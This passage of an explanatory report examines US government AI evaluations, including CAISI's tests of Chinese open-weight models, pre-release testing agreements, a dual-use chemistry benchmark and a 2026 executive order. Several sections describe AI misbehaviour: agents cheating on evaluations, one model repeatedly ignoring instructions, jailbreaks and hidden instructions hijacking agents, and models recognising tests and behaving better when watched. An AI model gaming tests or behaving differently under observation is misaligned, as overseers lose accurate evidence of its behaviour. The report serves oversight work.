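NIST warns against expecting a model's results on AITE tasks to be similar to its results on new data and tasks. It hopes that "some generalization" will become possible when the program has many more tasks.

The warning is reasonable given how the tests are designed. The genome images come from difficult regions, so error rates would probably be different across the whole genome. In the public-safety test, someone has already picked out the frames that show the start, middle and end of any event. A system monitoring a live camera would have to find those moments itself, in unscripted emergencies.

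Testing models on more tasks would make their average accuracy more reliable, just as adding questions to a test reduces sampling error. If a model's accuracy typically varied by 15 percentage points from one task to another, its average over three randomly chosen tasks would have a standard error of almost 9 points. With 100 tasks, the error would be 1.5 points. But NIST picks tasks that are easy to add and likely to matter, so AITE's tasks are not a random sample. A high average over 100 image tasks would still be poor evidence of how well a model writes software.

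The warning also limits what AITE can contribute to AI safety. Kelley describes the program as focused on "AI model safety analysis" and as part of the Trump administration's effort to improve safety through voluntary submissions. The first three tests measure how accurately a model reads images, so a model that does well on all of them could still help someone build a weapon.

A narrow score is most useful to the data provider. A laboratory that wants to automate the tuning of its own quantum dots doesn't need the result to generalize far, provided its future diagrams resemble the ones it supplied. Model developers have less to gain. Face recognition companies submit software partly because government buyers read NIST's rankings. A company selling a general chatbot might not win many customers with a good score on charge stability diagrams. AITE may find it easier to attract datasets than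 leading models, unless agencies begin to supply tests based on work they intend to buy.

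## CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

AITE has to wait for developers to submit their models. But CAISI can download an open-weight model and test it itself, so the developer can't refuse, withdraw or send in a specially prepared version. CAISI has evaluated models from several Chinese companies this way, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four leading American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models cost more to use, were far easier to attack, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying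 rates, which could be 8% against 2% or 80% against 20%. It also depends on which narratives CAISI considers inaccurate.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished assessing it 22 days later, on 8 July, and published the assessment on 17 July. By comparison, Intel's encryption module spent 341 days in NIST's queue. CAISI was faster partly because it didn't have to declare the model safe or unsafe. It assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in September.

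### Running a downloaded model

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded the model's parameters from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. Z.ai therefore never saw the test questions and, unlike developers in the ARIA pilot, could not change the model during testing. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests on the same parameters.

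CAISI's choices in running the model could still affect its scores. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter with less numerical precision, because Z.ai appears to offer that version to its own users. It also followed Z.ai's recommended settings. To check for mistakes, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. For V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond only.

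This check would catch a badly damaged or misconfigured model. But GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions, and CAISI found its largest gaps in agentic tests, where a model uses software tools to work through many steps. Matching the developer's score on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence that those tools suit the model. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the instructions, tools and budgets differ.

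The budget limits how much text a model may read and write, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. CAISI counts each output token in full, adds 23% of the distinct input tokens, and adds 2% of all input tokens, including repeats. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct ones, but takes in 10 million altogether because it rereads its earlier work at every step. It has used

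200,000 + 0.23 × 500,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens,

which is more than the 500,000 allowed for a task in SWE-bench Verified. Giving every model the same budget makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it penalizes a model that needs more words to reach the same answer. A user might happily pay for those words if they were cheap.

CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions with their external filters turned off, so that blocked requests would not lower the scores. Both the American and Chinese models kept any tendency to refuse requests that they had learned in training.

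### From test results to a rating

CAISI combines the benchmark results into one rating per model with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. This lets CAISI compare models that were not all given the same tests, provided the tests overlap enough.

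The version CAISI uses has the same basic equation as the simplest mixed model in AI 800-3. CAISI converts the results to a scale like the one for chess ratings. If a model has rating R and a task has difficulty D on the same scale, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability rating. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten.

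In the May evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1,260 and V4 Pro had 800, each with a margin of 28 points. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 999. The difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is 460 points, so on any given task GPT-5.5's odds are

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4 Pro's are 1 to 14, which is a chance of about 7%. On easier tasks the same ratio produces a smaller gap:

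| GPT-5.5's chance of success | V4 Pro's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 88% |

The ratio applies to single tasks and can't be inferred from benchmark averages. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA Diamond. If every question were equally hard, V4 Pro should have scored about 63%, but it scored 90%. This is partly because the questions vary in difficulty, and many are easy for both models. V4 Pro may also be better at exam questions than at other work. A single rating can't express such a difference, because the method assumes that a model stronger on one task is stronger on all of them.

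The rating therefore depends on which tasks CAISI includes and how much weight each receives. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. V4 Pro came close to the American models in mathematics, where it scored between 96% and 97% on three tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. A company choosing a model for mathematical work would have little reason to give abstract puzzles as much weight as mathematics.

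### How "eight months behind" is derived

To measure how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones, CAISI plots each model's rating against its release date. It fits one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it has a higher rating than every earlier model from its country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is how much later Chinese models reached a given rating.

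The lines were about eight months apart in May. CAISI also compared V4 Pro with individual models and found that it performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If GPT-5's rating was roughly 800, the best American rating rose by about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. V4 Pro's margin of 28 points would equal only about two weeks of progress at that rate.

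The choice of tests matters much more than that margin. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's scale puts V4 Pro 199 points below Opus 4.6, so it would solve about 24% of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving. Both comparisons could be accurate for the tasks they cover. DeepSeek was free to pick benchmarks that made its model look good, while CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results.

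GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In cybersecurity it performed like Opus 4.6, which put it about four months behind. V4 Pro had been eight months behind, so the Chinese models had apparently narrowed the gap, but CAISI had also changed its tests. For GLM-5.2 it added ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, and dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done poorly. Some of the improvement may come from that substitution.

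### Do private tests expose tuning?

CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps its tasks private. A model receives a working command-line tool, a program that people operate by typing commands, and has to rewrite it in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden test cases on the new version and records the percentage it passes.

GLM-5.2 did as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the public GPQA Diamond but far worse on PortBench. It is tempting to conclude that Z.ai had tuned its model to well-known tests, or trained it on their answers, and that the private test exposed this. The difference on PortBench is 19 points with a standard error of about 6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the rest of CAISI's results make the conclusion less convincing:

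| Benchmark | Kind of task | Access | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| FrontierScience | Harder science questions | Public | 74.5% | 79.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking challenges | Public | 39.3% | 48.4% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | Public | 21.4% | 38.1% |
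| PortBench | Rewriting software | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% |

GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.8 on science questions but well behind it on all four agentic tests, three of which are public. These results are what one would expect if GLM-5.2 knew science but was worse at long practical tasks, whether or not Z.ai had tuned it to the public tests. Its lower score on PortBench could reflect either tuning or weaker agentic ability, because PortBench is the only private test in the table and is also agentic.

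The gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 on PortBench isn't unusually large when measured in odds. Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, and about 2.3 times on ExploitBench. These ratios are rough because they use average scores as the chance of success on a single task, but they give no sign that GLM-5.2 did worse simply because a test was private.

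A comparison with GPT-5.5 gives more support to the suspicion of tuning. GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified but 5 times as high on PortBench. However, Opus 4.8 shows a similar pattern, beating GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified (87.1% to 81.0%) but trailing it on PortBench (60.7% to 78.0%). If the pattern were proof of tuning, it would implicate Anthropic as well. The companies' models may instead be good at different kinds of programming.

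The results for V4 Pro include a better clue. V4 Pro was 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 but only one point behind on GPQA Diamond. The ARC-AGI-2 questions came from a set that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, though a few outside parties may have seen them. The weak score here did not come from a programming task, but abstract puzzles still require a different skill from science questions, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

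A fairer test of tuning would change only whether the questions were public. CAISI could pay scientists to write about 200 new questions in the style of GPQA Diamond, keep them secret, and see whether GLM-5.2's score fell by more than Opus 4.8's. The new questions might be harder, but that would affect both models. Each score would have a standard error of about 2 points, so if the errors were independent, the difference between the two falls would have a standard error of about 4 points. The experiment could therefore detect heavy tuning that added 8 points or more, but probably not a small amount.

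Z.ai and DeepSeek never receive PortBench's tasks, but OpenAI and Anthropic do, because CAISI reaches their models through cloud services. There is no evidence that either company has kept or used the tasks. But if CAISI uses PortBench for years, the American developers will have had chances to learn from it that the Chinese developers did not, and CAISI will need new tasks to rule out this advantage.

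### Prompts and tools

For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt published by Z.ai, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower, which is a large effect for an instruction about the format of an answer. Perhaps the automatic scoring sometimes failed to find GLM-5.2's answer when it was in a different format.

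The prompt was enough to change the models' ranking. With it, GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of the three mathematics tests, by 98.6% to 97.1% and by 97.8% to 95.7%. A 5% lower score on each would have put it behind on all three. The scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro match those from the May evaluation, which suggests that CAISI reused them and that these models did not get Z.ai's prompt. If so, GLM-5.2 had help that they lacked, though the prompt might not have raised their scores.

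CAISI's use of the prompt is consistent with the draft AI 800-2, which lists performance optimization among its principles. An evaluator who wanted to make GLM-5.2 look bad could have given every model a plain prompt and described this as equal treatment.

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the prompt does. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 hacking problems, as many as some set-ups with closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside software that Graphistry built to direct its work. A buyer comparing these two scores would be comparing combinations of model and software.

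CAISI published two different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench within a week of each other. Its own assessment reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute, reported 24%. The difference is nearly three times the first score's standard error, so the set-up or scoring had probably changed.

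Developers' scores on this benchmark are even harder to compare with CAISI's. *GLM-5.3* (2026), the later model's description on Hugging Face, sets out Z.ai's method for ExploitBench.

Z.ai gave the model credit for every capability it reached in any of three rounds. A model with a 30% chance of reaching a capability in each round would get credit 66% of the time if the rounds were independent. Z.ai also ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while CAISI had used a simpler agent program for GLM-5.2.

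### Agents that cheat

An agent cheats on a test when it earns credit through a shortcut, such as looking up a published solution, instead of using the ability the test is meant to measure. The problem is common enough that NIST features a CAISI post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations" on its research blog.

Cheating differs from contamination because it happens during the test. A model that has never seen a task can still look up the answer, and using new tasks doesn't prevent cheating if the agent can access the scoring program. Cheating can also distort scores badly. An agent that can honestly solve 40% of the tasks and finds the answers to a quarter of the rest will score 55%. An evaluator who looked only at the total might rank it above a more capable agent that solved 50% honestly.

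In a recent example, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GLM-5.3 had reached correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). As a precaution in its own tests, Z.ai had switched off the model's web tools for ExploitBench and allowed connections to only a few essential websites, such as those that supply standard software packages.

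Cheating also complicates comparisons between countries' models. If one developer's models cheat more often than others, their scores will overstate their capabilities on any test that doesn't catch it. Public agentic tests are especially vulnerable to this because solutions to many of their tasks are on the internet. Some of the difference between a model's public and private scores could therefore come from cheating during the test, even if its developer never trained it on the answers.

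### Safeguards and hijacking

CAISI also tested how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them. It also tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. These did not help much, and even the best tended to make the answers less detailed.

But when CAISI gave the model the work without the malicious explanation, the model never refused to build an attack on ten ExploitBench tasks. The sample is small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. Still, the result shows that a test made up of openly malicious requests can be misleading, since an attacker can leave out the motive.

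For these tests, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on, as they would be for the public, and ran GLM-5.2 without any added filters. This comparison is reasonable for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, because that person gets no filters, but it doesn't show how safe Z.ai's own online service is. CAISI also points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the refusals it learned in training, so the results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

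GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. CAISI planted attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. For each model and situation, it used one set of examples to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then searched automatically for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed ones.

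### GLM-5.3 and the other evaluators

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company could not recall the model's parameters once it had released them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it withheld the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

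In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and also ran their own tests. In those tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and check the results for that model.

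AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

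These repeat tests are a major advantage of auditing open-weight models. A sceptic in any country can start from the same GLM-5.3 weights that CAISI could use. Nobody outside NIST can rerun its face recognition tests, because the photographs are secret and the software belongs to the developers.

### A US agency judging Chinese models

Critics have good reason to ask whether CAISI is neutral. Its official tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems and looking for "malign foreign influence" in them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the center "likely has its own political agenda". This concern is strongest for PortBench, because an American agency wrote the test, holds the questions, runs the models and finds the American ones ahead, while Z.ai can't inspect any of the tasks.

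Staff could bias an evaluation without falsifying any scores. Those who use American models every day might unknowingly design tasks that suit those models, or look harder for a configuration error when an American model does badly. Committing to benchmarks in advance prevents staff from picking them after seeing the results, but they could still pick ones on which they expect a large gap.

CAISI's conduct offers some reassurance. It used Z.ai's settings and mathematics prompt, reproduced some of the developers' scores, and published findings that favour the Chinese models. For example, it found that V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This reversed the 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models cost more. CAISI also said GLM-5.2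 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. The agencies gave the model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Having a British partner makes it harder for American officials to skew a result unnoticed, though Britain is an ally and may share some of their assumptions. Moonshot had not yet released the model's parameters when the agencies published their results, and they could run only some tests because of how the model was hosted.

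Other evaluators have reached similar conclusions about cyber ability. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the two models CAISI also used for comparison. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for GLM-5.3. It is very unlikely that CAISI, Irregular and Epoch AI would all find a gap that did not exist.

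There is less agreement on whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart in May showed the American lead widening, but The Decoder points to an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis in which the gap stayed roughly constant. Two months later, CAISI estimated a smaller gap for GLM-5.2 than it had for V4 Pro. A claim about a trend needs more support than a claim about one model because it depends on comparing tests from different dates, so critics are right to be more cautious about this one.

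CAISI could answer much of the objection without publishing PortBench. It could let a body from a country with no leading AI developer inspect the tasks and run them on American and Chinese models. It could release the results for each task, with the tasks disguised, so that statisticians could recalculate the ratings with different weights. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test file before a new model comes out. This short code is computed from the file and would change if even one character of the file changed. When CAISI retired the tasks and released them, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had altered the test after seeing how the models did.

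## Tests of unreleased models under voluntary agreements

CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees, whereas it could download GLM-5.2 without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

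### What the agreements provide

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators could use questions that the government would not want to send to a company.

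CAISI needs versions with weakened safeguards because it can't measure what a model can do on tasks the model refuses. If a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of them, it will score about 30%. An attacker who gets past the refusals could use it to solve the full 60%. Evaluators also need the version that the public will use, so that they can test how hard it is to get past its safeguards.

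The developer makes most of the decisions, including whether to take part, and NIST describes any improvements that follow as voluntary. In NIST's face recognition tests, a company can't withdraw its software after submitting it, and NIST publishes the score under the company's name. The announcement of the CAISI agreements includes neither rule. It also doesn't include the text of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell how long CAISI has access to a model, whether it sees the final version, or whether the company can stop it from publishing its findings.

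The developers also help improve the tests. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it is contributing technical expertise and operational experience to the government's methods. This help is probably valuable because Microsoft knows a great deal about how its systems fail, but a company that works on the methods also learns what evaluators look for.

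The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes a government "choke point" on AI releases, thinks the voluntary approach is enough. It says developers could share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would give agencies time to find threats and respond through existing channels. This would need no new law. The institute also fears that later administrations would use any power to block models for political ends.

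### Forty evaluations and few public reports

The public record of tests on unreleased American models consists mainly of two reports, published in November and December 2024. UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They gave the models tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software development and compared the results with those of earlier models. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), and the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). If the two results were independent, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 11 points. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because the models faced the same challenges, but 40 challenges is still a small test. The American institute also tried public jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

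Those models are long out of date, and the reports are now useful mostly as examples of what the two governments were once willing to publish. NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That total may include tests done after release, and it doesn't show how many different models CAISI tested or how thoroughly.

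All the model evaluations in NIST's list of CAISI news since 2024 have been of Chinese models. The latest joint test with Britain, in July 2026, was of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was already available to the public. The test included American models for comparison. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most capable models, with their filters off, could run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

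Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or show attackers what to try. But outsiders can't repeat these tests, as they can with tests of GLM-5.2, so the public has to trust CAISI more for American models than for Chinese ones, with less evidence.

### Who writes the questions about dangerous chemistry

Few people can write good questions about dangerous chemistry, and an answer key could help someone cause harm. CAISI worked on this subject with Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to businesses and governments. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025, and Scale announced the first resulting benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026.

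The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI and other federal experts helped define the scope and categories. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, then wrote 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them (Sehwag, *Introducing DualChem*, 2026). The questions cover subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules.

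Each question is meant to be ambiguous, so that either a student or a poisoner might ask it. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of a question about synthesizing a protein, where the same process could produce a useful material or a harmful one. Older safety benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed that a model may refuse those requests and still help someone who leaves out the motive.

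Scale tested more than 30 models on the questions. The models averaged about 50% correct, and the best reached about 67%. In Scale's test of uplift, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one.

The people who had help thus did slightly worse than the average model alone. If the questions were comparable, these people added little to what the model told them, and someone with less training might have gained even more. But they may have had a weaker model or harder questions. Sehwag's summary also omits the number of participants and the margin of error for the 16-point gain.

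Models often recognized a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' severity ratings also agreed only weakly with the experts'. The summary doesn't report how much the experts agreed with one another. TREC's assessors disagreed about most of their documents, and if chemists are similarly divided over which questions are dangerous, a model can't agree closely with all of them.

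Scale keeps the questions private. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the data had to be new to every model, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. But the developers of closed models may already have received the questions during Scale's tests. Independent chemists can't check the answers for mistakes unless CAISI clears a few of them to review a sample.

### From correct answers to real danger

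A good score on written questions doesn't prove that a model makes an attack more likely. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that evaluators ask what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. They should identify the attacker, the step the attacker finds hardest, and how much the model helps with that step. DualChem's comparison with unaided chemists partly answers this, but only for written questions.

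In biology, how much language models help novices has depended on whether the tasks were done on computers or in a laboratory. In a study of computer-based tasks that Scale AI did with the biosecurity group SecureBio, novices with language models consistently beat novices who had only the internet, and on several benchmarks they beat trained experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a laboratory experiment in which 153 novices tried a series of tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic code. Among those with language models, 5.2% completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

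These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI help runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the experiment can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the completion rate. The models tested also date from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. The result therefore doesn't justify assuming that today's models are harmless, though it is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of danger.

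Benchmarks on dangerous subjects also become less useful over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators can no longer learn anything about new models from many of the tasks. Recent gains were concentrated in a smaller group of difficult tasks, which in theory are relevant to real risks. The average score on a whole benchmark can therefore barely change while models improve on the tasks that matter most. If every model passes 80% of the tasks, a rise from 20% to 50% on the rest adds only 6 points to the average.

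### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the administration began to take more control of testing. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers.

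Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

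NIST has only a small part in this. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, and the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are in charge. They consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director. BGR notes that Commerce was missing from that part of the draft. CAISI had been testing models' cyber abilities for developers since 2024, but the order made the NSA responsible for the threshold. The NSA knows far more about real attacks than CAISI does, but it is secretive, and a developer near a classified threshold can't easily check whether the benchmark is sound.

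Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy institute, raised two objections to the threshold. It considers only cyber abilities, so it might not cover a model that could help with biological weapons or speed up AI research. The process could also miss models that companies use internally and never release, which are often the most capable. The second objection applies to CAISI's agreements too, since a developer that doesn't plan to release a model may see little reason for pre-release testing.

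### Is it a license?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 meant for the public (Brennan Center, 2026). The Brennan Center describes the action as a ban on use by foreigners, but in practice the public lost access to both models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the action apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and argues that it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

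Two weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company began with a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said it had planned an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration cleared a broad release. Anthropic's models had become available again on 1 July.

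The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it. De Mooy (2026) began *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* with the most basic question, which models the framework covers. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter for CAISI's joint tests with Britain.

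Conner argues that the result is, in effect, a licensing system. The argument appears most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote as vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In Conner's view, no single step created a license, but the government now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when a company may release a model. After the action against Anthropic, a company that receives a "request" has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

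The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without creating a formal licensing system. Just Security, a legal publication, adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system through this order because the order cites no law that would allow one.

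The disclaimer is good evidence about the order but weak evidence about the system as a whole, because the pressure on developers comes from export controls, which rest on a separate legal power that the order did not limit. OpenAI could presumably have refused the request and released GPT-5.6 anyway, so it did not need a license in the ordinary sense. But the arrangement was less voluntary than the term suggests, since the government asked for a delay and later gave its approval, and the only company known to have had its models restricted had lost access to its own market within hours or days.

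An actual license would in some ways be better for developers. A company seeking validation of its encryption module at least knows the standard and sees the reviewers' comments. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes a law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review.

The dispute also affects how much CAISI can learn. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards gives the government the most alarming evidence it could have about that model. The risk is reasonable if the worst outcome is private advice, but much bigger if another part of the Commerce Department might use the findings to stop the release. Developers could respond by sharing less, or by sharing more to stay on good terms. A memorandum with the General Services Administration gives CAISI a less threatening source of influence.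 NIST says the memorandum will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, so a company that wants government customers would have its own reason to take the test, as with encryption.

### When a model recognizes a test

Early access doesn't help much if a model behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. Suppose a model would break its rules in a share h of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes a share r of tests. Evaluators will then measure

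observed rate = (1 − r) × h.

If h is 5% and r is 80%, they will see a rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

As a standards agency, NIST usually makes its tests precise and repeatable so that two laboratories get the same result, but a test that never changes is easier for a model to recognize. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem, because a model can notice that a situation looks artificial even if it has never seen the question.

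The evidence suggests that models are recognizing tests more often. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report quoted by Mowshowitz, found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Evaluators often look for such signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this method is becoming less dependable, because leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

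Evaluators can measure whether a model that recognizes a test also behaves differently because of it. They could run the same tasks twice, once as realistically as possible and once with a note saying that the task is a test. If a model breaks a rule in 6% of the realistic runs and 2% of the labeled ones, recognizing the test affects its behavior. Equal rates would be some reassurance, though the model may have recognized both versions as tests. With early access, CAISI could repeat the experiment on several versions of a model and report a problem while the developer could still fix it.

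### When a test reaches real systems

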